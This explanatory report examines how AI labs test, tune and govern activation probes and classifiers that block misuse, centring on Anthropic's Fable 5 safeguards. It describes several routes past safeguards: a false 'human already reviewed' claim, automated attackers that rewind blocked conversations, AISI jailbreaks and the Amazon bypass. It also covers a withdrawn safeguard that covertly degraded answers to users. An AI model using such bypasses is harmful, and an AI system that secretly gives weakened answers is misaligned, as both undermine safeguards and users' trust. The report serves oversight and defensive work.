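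These tests require a lot of traffic. If one in 1,000 exchanges is a harmless one from a security engineer, the company has to go through 6 million exchanges to collect 6,000 of them, and it has to know which users are security engineers. Most users never state a profession, so the company may have to use topics instead or ask vetted professionals to take part. The company also has to break down misses in the same way. With five languages and six kinds of attack, showing a miss rate below 1% for every combination takes about 9,000 independent attacks, which few companies will have. They can test fewer combinations or accept looser limits, but they should publish which combinations they left out.

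### Looking through the unflagged traffic

At realistic base rates, a random audit finds very few of the harmful exchanges a probe misses. If the probe in the hypothetical service missed all 100 harmful exchanges, staff who read 10,000 random unflagged exchanges would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

Staff can find more missed attacks by reading more of the exchanges where misses are likely. In a system like Anthropic's, about 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges would go to the second stage, which clears nearly all of them. If 80 of the 100 missed attacks are in that group, reading 10,000 exchanges from it gives a 77% chance of finding at least one. Staff read one in 55 of these exchanges, so each miss they find represents about 55. Part of the audit should still be drawn at random from all exchanges, because the worst misses are attacks that the probe scored low with high confidence.

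Anthropic had to carry out an audit of this kind after a failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises the company's own account, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Afterwards the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

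Using Sonnet 5 to flag transcripts lets a company examine more text than people could read. But how reassuring the results are depends on what share of harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 misses, and reading the flagged ones doesn't measure that. Planting some known harmful transcripts among the others would have given an estimate.

### When the model or the traffic changes

A probe depends on the internals of one model version, so it needs new tests when the model's weights change. Anthropic's team developed its probe on Claude Sonnet 4, then used activations from Sonnet 4.5 when guarding that model. The company should repeat the offline tests with the new model and its probe, then run another shadow period, using a text classifier in the probe's place until both are finished.

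Changes to the detector also need both kinds of test. The retrained Fable 5 classifier that blocked Amazon's technique also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier to refuse less, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic doesn't describe either classifier as a probe, but developers of probes face the same trade-off.

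Users and attackers change their behavior even when the company leaves its system unchanged, and engineers call the result drift. A falling flag rate could mean fewer attacks, new disguised attacks or a broken probe. The company can tell these apart by running the same set of known cases through the service every day. If the scores for those cases change, the model or software has changed, but if only the live scores change, the traffic has changed.

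Researchers have also built drift alarms that work without labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains probes on a safety classifier's own activations to estimate when its verdict is wrong. It reports that a label-free alarm detected all ten attack campaigns injected into the traffic of Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, but the median attack rate was 11.5% when the alarm first went off. An alarm with that sensitivity could detect a surge in attacks but not one attacker among 100,000 ordinary users.

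*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) instead compares the classifier with a second one that attackers haven't optimised against. The operator measures how often the two disagree on harmless traffic and raises an alarm when disagreement stays above that level. The paper cautions that an attacker who knows about the second classifier may be able to fool both.

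### A way to switch the rule off

According to The Next Web, the contractors' traffic at Anthropic went unchecked because a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging. Flagged exchanges left no record, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

Switching off a controller should stop it from enforcing policy but leave it running as a monitor, so enforcement and recording need separate controls. Any account exempt from refusals should still appear in the log. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes software with a similar design, which manages a company's use of several AI providers. Usage tracking is always on, and enforcement has its own switch. The software records every policy change and shows administrators which version they have saved and which is in force. If a new version fails to load, the old one stays active.

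The company also has to practise using the switch. It can turn enforcement off for a few test accounts, send a request the probe is known to flag, and confirm that the answer arrives and the log entry appears. It should measure how long the change takes to reach every server, then turn enforcement back on and repeat the request. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in their infrastructure created effective jailbreaks during development, so the test should run through the real service rather than a copy of the classifier.

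Another safeguard must take the probe's place while it is off. A company that had replaced two text classifiers with Anthropic's design could bring them back, but its safeguards would then need about eight times as much computing power. If the company hasn't reserved that capacity, it may have to keep using a faulty probe during an emergency.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Government testers have had unusually good access to some of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which received early versions of the classifiers, the classifiers' scores, internal documentation, and models with and without protection. The testers found several ways to get past the safeguards. A false claim that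 a human had already reviewed the text was enough to get past a classifier. Another method led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

Published results from outside testers mostly concern misses. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that experts needed 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. Protection also varies by subject within a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a speaker from the institute, jailbreaking one model took around five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and around ten minutes for other harmful ones. A company that quoted only the five-hour figure would be reporting the protection on its best-defended subject.

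Outsiders are less able to test for false positives. Anyone can send harmless questions and count the refusals, but only the company knows how often real users ask such questions. The 0.05% flag rate, the 5.5% sent to the second stage and the computing overhead reported for Constitutional Classifiers++ all come from Anthropic. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper passed peer review at a major machine learning conference, but peer reviewers don't normally inspect a company's traffic. Sometimes the public learns even the results of outside tests from the developer, as with the US government's tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

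Access also depends on the developer's consent. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the British institute couldn't test that model before its release in September 2026, although similar US organisations could. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and has promised in its roadmap to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments can support their funding, access and independence. If these evaluators can sample the logs themselves, they could check the false positive rate for security engineers, which red-teaming from outside wouldn't reveal.

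## Where AI laboratories have drawn the line

In February 2026, Anthropic used probes to flag possible cyber misuse of its newest model. By June, a probe was helping determine whether the company's best public model would answer a request. In those four months, Anthropic changed what a flag does, how many harmless requests trigger it and, for about two days, whether some users would find out about it. OpenAI and Google also read activations. The companies differ mainly in what happens after a flag.

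### From flagging to blocking

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software during testing. Such findings can help maintainers repair the software but can also help attackers break in, so Anthropic added probes that read the model's activations while it writes. Cyber Security News reports that there are six probes, all for cybersecurity.

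These probes started as monitors. Anthropic said it was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic and admitted that this would create friction for legitimate security researchers, but it described real-time blocking only as a possible next step. Four months later, it still described Opus 4.6 as having no cyber safeguards that block traffic.

Anthropic introduced automatic blocking with Opus 4.7 in April. It had just restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, to selected defenders, and it wanted to try new safeguards on weaker models before releasing a similar model to the public. Starting with weaker models is sensible because an attack that gets past an untested rule does less damage when the model is weaker. Anthropic also experimented with limiting Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training.

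Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories of blocked use. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, has little or no legitimate purpose. High-risk use includes the security engineer's exploit.

Anthropic tested its safeguards with an automated attacker built from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. The attacker tried to get other models to complete short cyber tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could rewind or restart the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards. With Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, it completed 5%.

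Some of these tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, so 73% isn't the share of dangerous requests that Opus 4.7 would answer. Still, all three models had blocking safeguards. The word "blocking" is used whether a patient attacker usually gets around the rule or is usually stopped by it.

### Fable 5 and the model behind it

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out together on 9 June and have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and everyone else got Fable 5, which has additional safeguards. The classifiers that protect Fable 5 are therefore most of what separates it from Mythos 5.

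*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* describes the cyber safeguard, which has the same two stages as Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe on all traffic and then a language model whose judgement the system combines with the probe's. Anthropic trained this version on cyber attacks, many of which its automated red-teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because those would make widespread abuse possible.

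Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, for distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and for the development of frontier AI models. The card describes a probe only for the cyber safeguard, so the other classifiers may or may not read activations.

The effect of a flag depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the main programming interface, the system blocks the request and returns the category of reason for the block, but a developer can choose to have another model answer automatically. In some other interfaces, the switch to another model is automatic and nobody can turn it off. For the same score, the engineer could therefore get a weaker answer in the app and an error message in a tool her employer built.

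Fallback to Opus 4.8 prevents only the harm that Fable 5 could do and Opus 4.8 could not. For cyber attacks, that difference is large. Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to write exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. An attacker whom the system sends to Opus 4.8 loses most of the newer model's advantage but can still get whatever help Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow.

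The cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The episodes aren't independent, because each vulnerability appears ten times. If they were, the result would suggest a miss rate below about 2%. If all ten attempts on a vulnerability always had the same result, the test would provide only as much evidence as 41 independent cases.

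The flag came after 27 turns on average. Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the cyber tasks in its launch tests, so those early turns may have contained little of value. But an agent connected to a real system can take many actions in 27 turns.

Testers had some success getting around the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious agentic task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version, and then used Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox.

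A public bounty programme produced about 100,000 attempts and only two successes, both on simpler tasks. That is encouraging, but the participants couldn't rewind a blocked conversation or automate their attacks through the API, both of which a serious attacker would do. They were also attacking Opus 4.8, which has the same text classifier as Fable 5 but a separate probe trained on the same data. The private programme, which did test Fable 5, had no successes in 2,000 submissions. Anthropic thinks the classifiers should hold out for only several days of continuous attack by top experts.

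### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A company sets the margin by choosing the probe score at which to start blocking requests, so the margin is not a property of the probe itself.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests related to cybersecurity. The same classifier scores them all, and the company compares two thresholds. (The numbers are invented.)

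| Kind of request | Number | Blocked at 0.8 | Blocked at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 85 | 98 |
| Low-risk, probably defensive | 900 | 90 | 540 |
| Harmless | 9,000 | 45 | 450 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 stops 13 more harmful requests and 855 more harmless ones, or about 66 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The company cannot determine from measurements of the classifier whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

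The harm estimates used earlier to set thresholds can also be used to judge whether a wider margin, meaning a lower threshold, is justified. If stopping a harmful request prevents 10,000 units of harm and a wrong refusal causes 200, the lower threshold prevents an extra 130,000 units but causes an extra 171,000, so the company should keep the higher one. If the system instead sends flagged requests to a weaker model, and this causes a legitimate user only 20 units of harm, the extra wrong flags cause 17,100 units. Even if fallback prevents only half as much harm as refusal, the lower threshold still prevents an extra 65,000. A useful fallback model can therefore justify a much wider margin, which may be why Anthropic introduced the two together.

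Choosing a threshold also requires a view of which requests the company wants to stop. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as ransomware, which Fable 5's classifiers should always block
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and exploit development, which they should also block
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which they should often allow, though they still block a large fraction
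- benign use, such as debugging or installing security updates, which they should allow

The safety margin overlaps mostly with the third category, but it also includes some benign requests. The engineer's request for an exploit belongs to the second category. Anthropic says it expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to users it knows are legitimate. Blocking her request is therefore not a false positive by Anthropic's standard, and a more accurate probe wouldn't help her. She would need either a change of policy or a way to establish who she is.

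Finding vulnerabilities is more complicated, because Anthropic draws the line partly by what other models can do. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many widely available models can find, since defenders benefit from learning about them, but not flaws that only top experts could find. A request to "check this code for security problems" could lead to either kind, and the classifier may not be able to distinguish them until the model has started to answer.

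Anthropic says it chose the wide margin mainly for speed. Training a precise classifier takes time, and accepting a crude one let the company release Fable 5 sooner. It blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and it estimates that waiting for better safeguards there would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The earlier release benefited most users and increased Anthropic's revenue, but people who work in security and biology had to use the older model for much of their work.

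The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak may unlock only requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution, not the dangerous ones. The company then learns about the weakness before anybody has used it to do serious harm. But a report that someone "bypassed the safeguards" doesn't show which kind of request got through, and this ambiguity soon caused trouble.

### What "less than 5%" counts

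Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of questions that trigger them is a different quantity.

Suppose every session contains 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain a fallback. The share of requests that fall back could then be anywhere from 0.25%, if one request in each affected session falls back, to 5%, if every request in those sessions does. The published figure is compatible with both extremes, and with values outside this range if the affected sessions are unusually short or long.

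An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to any particular kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests practical coding tasks on a command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. On these figures, the safeguards removed about 70% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, but with 445 trials per model, chance could explain much of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, the safeguards made almost no difference. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

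The system card also gives a refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 on sensitive but harmless test questions. This is consistent with the other two figures because it counts how often the model declined to engage with a fixed set of prompts, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is not a refusal. None of these figures gives the share of harmless requests in real use that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model, which is what a security engineer or a biologist would most like to know.

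### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The restriction on frontier AI development originally worked differently. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, which Anthropic has since rewritten. In that version, when Fable 5 received requests about topics such as the systems that train large models or the design of AI chips, the safeguard would make its help less effective without telling the user. Fable 5 would not refuse or fall back to another model.

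The card named three methods as examples. A researcher might ask why a training run spread over 1,000 processors keeps stalling. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, perhaps by adding an instruction that she can't see. A steering vector shifts the model's activations as it writes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning uses a small addition to the model's weights, which Anthropic trains in advance and applies to her request. In each case she gets an answer that appears to be Fable 5's best attempt.

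Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could therefore be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests and had average traffic, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably send more traffic than most customers, so the true share may well have been lower.

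The company's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break the terms would gain the most.

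In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic says it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. An attacker who sees a notice learns that a wording failed and can keep changing the request until the notice stops appearing. Making a visible safeguard withstand this takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests with very few false positives, and Anthropic could release it quickly.

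The argument has some merit, because feedback does help attackers and a narrow rule affects fewer innocent people than a wide one. But concealment probably works worst against the developers Anthropic was most concerned about. A well-funded AI company can test Fable 5's advice on its own hardware or compare it with another model's answer, and would soon notice the problem. A student or a small research group is more likely to believe the weakened answer.

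Hidden errors are also hard to correct. If a safeguard visibly interrupts a harmless request, the user can complain, and the company can learn from enough complaints that its classifier is too broad. A researcher who never learns of the interruption can't report it. Anthropic may have been right that there were very few false positives, but nobody outside the company could have checked, and its own staff would have lost one of the usual ways to find them.

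Within hours, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, responded in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had every right to restrict its product, and he had no fundamental objection to the visible cyber and biology filters, even though they seemed very sensitive. He objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user, which he called "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it had elsewhere. The inconsistency made the rule look to him like a way to protect the company's lead rather than a safety measure.

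*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects other objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, said the "secret sabotage" lent weight to the view that companies exaggerate AI safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would now give weaker help with the AI part of research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said the rule targeted only frontier model development and wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work. But because the safeguard was invisible, a cancer researcher couldn't confirm that her work was unaffected.

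Jeremy Howard, who cofounded the research group Fast.ai, attacked the safety reasoning. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's advantage would grow. He proposed instead that the company with the best model promise not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so (Fortune, 2026). That would remove the appearance of self-interest, but it wouldn't address Anthropic's stated worry about other developers with weaker safeguards, since they would keep full access.

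On Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The system card's change log records the rewritten safeguard under 11 June. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which follows from its original argument that a safeguard people can probe needs a wider margin.

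The revised card still describes one problem with the first version, in a chapter on whether the model itself could be harmed. Early prototypes, which modified the model as it ran, caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic treated these as a possible welfare concern because the output resembled distress. They are also an engineering concern, since a change meant to make the model less useful on one subject disrupted its reasoning. According to Anthropic, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model, but that comparison does not measure the quality of its answers.

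The card gave the three methods as examples and didn't specify which of them Fable 5 used. It also didn't specify what signal identified the requests, which may have come from a probe or from a classifier that reads text. The episode therefore isn't a clear case of an internal signal controlling an internal change, though a steering vector, if one was used, would have been an internal change.

The critics knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had described it, in one paragraph of a 319-page document. If another company uses a similar safeguard without disclosing it, its users won't know to object.

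### A bypass and an export-control order

A second dispute began on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. This appears to be what the safeguards were meant to prevent.

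Anthropic's own tests led it to a less alarming interpretation. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic believed the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin, not any ability unique to Fable 5.

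If that account is right, the margin worked as intended. But the account comes from Anthropic, whose models the export controls covered and which had told the public that these requests were worth blocking. A government official who reads that a safeguard blocks a task, and then that someone has bypassed it, can reasonably conclude that something dangerous has got through. A wider margin will lead to more of these harmless bypasses that have to be explained.

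Anthropic responded with the retrained classifier described earlier, which blocks the technique almost every time but also flags harmless coding requests more often, interrupting programmers. This trade-off is odd because, by Anthropic's own account of the bypass, Haiku 4.5 can still do what the classifier stops Fable 5 from doing. The new classifier may have been necessary to get the models back online, but it seems to prevent little harm.

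The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". But the British institute found that a few hours were enough to get answers to single harmful questions. These findings may be consistent, because safeguards can stop a complete attack without stopping every answer along the way. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks.

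The company has since drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 regardless of its other scores.

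One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon technique would presumably also score zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. A scale like this could have given the company and the government a common way to discuss the report. But the score depends on which other tools the assessor tries, so it would be more credible if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

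### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic narrowed this restriction on 7 August. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and trained the classifier on new examples. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology.

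A company could achieve the same reduction by raising the threshold, but that would also let through more of the dangerous requests. Retraining can instead lower the scores of harmless requests while keeping those of dangerous ones high. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling the two apart. It did not publish miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from telling requests apart more accurately and how much from letting more of both kinds through.

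The 85% reduction also applies only to biology. Fable 5's total fallbacks would have fallen by about 43% if half of them had concerned biology, and by less than 9% if a tenth had.

Professional biologists gained less than patients and students. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier may be unable to distinguish a request for help with such work from a request for help making a poison, because the scientific steps are the same. As with the engineer's exploit, the remaining blocks mostly reflect a decision about an entire kind of work.

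### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI faced a similar choice on the same day in February as Anthropic, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan, OpenAI delayed full API access, limited some sensitive uses to vetted professionals, and strengthened monitoring. It took these precautions without definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack.

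Limiting access in advance avoids some of the difficulties of judging each request, because the company can check beforehand whether the engineer is honest instead of inferring it from one message. But this excludes people who never apply or can't prove who they are, and someone who passes the check can still misuse the model. Anthropic adopted a similar combination in June, giving trusted partners access to Mythos 5 and using classifiers for the general public.

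OpenAI later gave an internal signal a role in enforcement as well, in the pause-and-check design for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's classifier can only cause a delay, whereas the probe in Fable 5 can contribute to a refusal because its output still counts after the second classifier has processed the text.

The two systems are more alike in what they let through. In both, the later check examines only what the probe flagged, so if the probe's score is low, the user gets the answer unless another safeguard intervenes. A company may correctly say that its probe never blocks anything by itself, but the probe still lets nearly everything through without the later check, and its misses are as final as if it had full control. Limiting the probe's authority protects legitimate users from its false positives but does not help with the attacks it misses.

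For agents, OpenAI relies more on tracking the model's actions over many steps and reading its chain of thought, so it tries to keep that reasoning away from the graders used in training. Flagged behavior usually triggers an alert to staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also proposed letting urgent alerts pause a training run automatically. Such a pause would be a serious step for the company but would have little effect on anyone else, because customers would still get their answers.

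Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse, and the study by Kramár and colleagues gives unusually detailed error rates, including for cases where the probes did badly. The study covers when to flag a prompt, but it doesn't establish whether a Gemini user who is flagged, rightly or wrongly, gets a refusal, a weaker answer or only a log entry.

Anthropic's disclosures have nearly the opposite strengths. It has explained what happens to a flagged request, and it changed the rule when people objected. It published error rates on real traffic for its earlier weapons classifiers, but it hasn't done so for the Fable 5 probe. An outsider would need to know both the error rates and what happens after a flag to judge whether either company has given its signal the right amount of authority.

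The table compares the safeguards. "Not specified" in the last column means that the safeguard may read activations or only text.

| Organisation and use | Signal | Consequence | Does the user know? | What is public | Activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Six cyber probes | Flag; blocking announced as a possibility | No notice described | Number and purpose of the probes | Yes |
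| Anthropic, later Opus and Sonnet models | Automatic detection of cyber misuse | Block | Yes, from the block itself | Blocked categories; results of an automated attacker on two Opus models | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, cyber | Probe, then a language model | Fallback in apps; block by default in the main programming interface | Yes | Categories, attack tests, overall share of sessions with a fallback | Yes |
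| Anthropic, Fable 5, biology and chemistry | Classifiers | Same as for cyber | Yes | Topics covered; 85% fewer biology fallbacks in August | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, frontier AI development, at launch | Undisclosed | Weakened answer | No | Possible methods; about 0.03% of traffic | Steering could change them; reading them not specified |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, frontier AI development, after the reversal | Classifier | Same as for cyber | Yes | Topics covered and reasons | Not specified |
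| OpenAI, two GPT-5.6 models | Activation classifier, then a separate check | Pause, then block or resume | The answer visibly pauses | Order of the checks | Yes |
| OpenAI, its own agents | Actions and chain of thought, with probes according to press reports | Alert to staff; automatic pause of training proposed | No outside user involved | Detection times in two incidents | Mainly text and actions |
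| Google, Gemini, cyber | Probes, with a language model for uncertain cases in the study | Flag; the effect on users is not specified | Not specified | Error rates on test sets | Yes |

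## Who answers for an automatic decision

If a reviewer reads a flag and closes the security engineer's account, the engineer can ask who made the decision and why. An automatic refusal triggered by a probe also follows from people's decisions, perhaps made months earlier. Several people decided what counts as harm, which training examples were harmful, how high a score had to be, what a high score should trigger and who should be exempt. Their role may be easy to miss because nobody at the company has read the engineer's request.

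When the probe is a monitor, a reviewer can make up for mistakes in these decisions. If the threshold is too low, the reviewer dismisses the extra flags. If the labels ignore authorised testing, the reviewer can still read that the user's employer permitted it. The reviewer then answers for the outcome. When the probe is a controller, the same mistakes affect users directly, and one person's choice of threshold can block thousands of harmless users.

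### Five decisions that need an owner

Each decision needs one named person who can explain it and has the authority to change it. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work.

| Decision | Who should own it | What to record | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | The executive responsible for usage policy | The rule, examples on both sides of it, and the reasons | The same executive, after hearing from affected professions |
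| Labels on training examples | A subject expert, such as an experienced penetration tester | Instructions to labellers, how often they disagreed, how the expert settled disputes | The expert, within the rule; the probe then needs new tests |
| Threshold | A senior manager who answers for both missed attacks and wrong refusals | Error rates by group, assumed costs, alternatives considered | That manager; staff on duty may lower it briefly in an emergency |
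| Consequence | The executive who signs the safety case | The safety case and the criterion for rolling back | That executive; a stronger consequence needs a new safety case |
| Exemptions | An access team that doesn't report to sales | Evidence, scope and expiry date of each exemption | The access team, with a second person to confirm any withdrawal |

The threshold is the easiest to leave without a proper owner, because it looks like a technical setting. The engineers who built the probe know its error rates but not how a refusal affects a hospital. The sales team hears about refusals but rarely about missed attacks. An emergency change to the threshold should expire unless the owner renews it. Otherwise, a threshold that someone lowered during an attack may still be blocking harmless users a year later.

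Ownership matters most when something goes wrong, because the same refusal can come from any of the five decisions. If the policy forbids all exploit development, the system was right to refuse the engineer, and only the policy's owner can help her. If the policy allows authorised tests but the labellers marked every exploit request as harmful, the company needs new labels and a retrained probe. If her score of 0.77 only just passed the threshold of 0.75, the manager should find out how many other engineers score in that range. If her employer already has an exemption that nobody switched on, an administrator can fix the problem in minutes. A support desk can usually fix only this last problem. For the others, it must pass her complaint to the right owner, or the system will refuse her again.

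### What a company can truthfully tell the user

A reason connects a rule to a fact about the case, and the user can dispute either. The company knows its rule, but a score of 0.77 doesn't establish any fact about the engineer's purpose. The score is therefore not a reason, and the company can't truthfully tell her that it detected malicious intent.

The company can still tell her what happened, which rule it applied and what she can do next, without accusing her of anything. An honest notice might read: "Software stopped this answer because the conversation resembles requests for exploit development, which we provide only to verified organisations. No person has reviewed it. If you do authorised testing, your employer can apply for access."

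Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes a shorter notice. When a classifier refuses a request, the developer's software receives a category, such as "cyber", and usually a one-sentence explanation. In the guide's example, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm", which is a claim about the request rather than the person. Anthropic also tells developers that harmless security work can trigger this category. If a refusal fits none of the named categories, the category and explanation are both empty. The engineer sees the notice only if the developer chose to display it.

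Even a notice about "your message" may be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory. If the engineer uploads an incident report that quotes an attacker's code and asks for a summary, the code may trigger the block although she never typed it.

A fallback can also outlast the message that caused it. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses include the name of the model that answered, but not the marker for a switch, because no classifier triggered a refusal on that turn. If the developer displays only the marker, the engineer will think the stronger model is back.

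The company could also show her which words scored highest. That would help her rephrase, but it would give an attacker a list of words to replace. A sensible compromise is to show the words to the person who hears her appeal instead.

### Whether the rule should be public

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues for disclosure, starting from a safeguard, since withdrawn, that secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says the model should make clear when it isn't helping as well as it can. The safeguard plausibly made the system as a whole hide this. So a company can train a model to be honest, and publish that aim, while the software around the model makes the system less honest with users.

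Forethought, a research organisation, worries most about undisclosed interventions. A company can switch a conditional rule on or off quickly and apply it to very few people, such as the members of one political party or a single person. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a change in the model's training. Governments could also press companies that are able to do this to use such rules, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech.

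The proposed remedy is for companies to pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. They would have to announce their disclosed rules prominently rather than in an obscure part of a system card. They would also write a "system spec" that covers the model and the software around it. Forethought concedes that such pledges offer rather weak protection until third parties can verify them. Even so, a secret rule would then break the company's pledge, and an employee could recognise the breach and report it.

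Anthropic argued for secrecy on the grounds that a visible safeguard has to withstand repeated testing by attackers. Suppose a rule catches 80% of the rewordings of a harmful request. An attacker who sees each refusal can try again, and ten independent attempts give him an 89% chance of getting through at least once. To keep that chance at 20%, the rule would have to catch about 98% of rewordings. With the same probe, that requires a lower threshold, which would also block more harmless requests. An attacker who can't tell a weakened answer from a good one doesn't know when he has succeeded.

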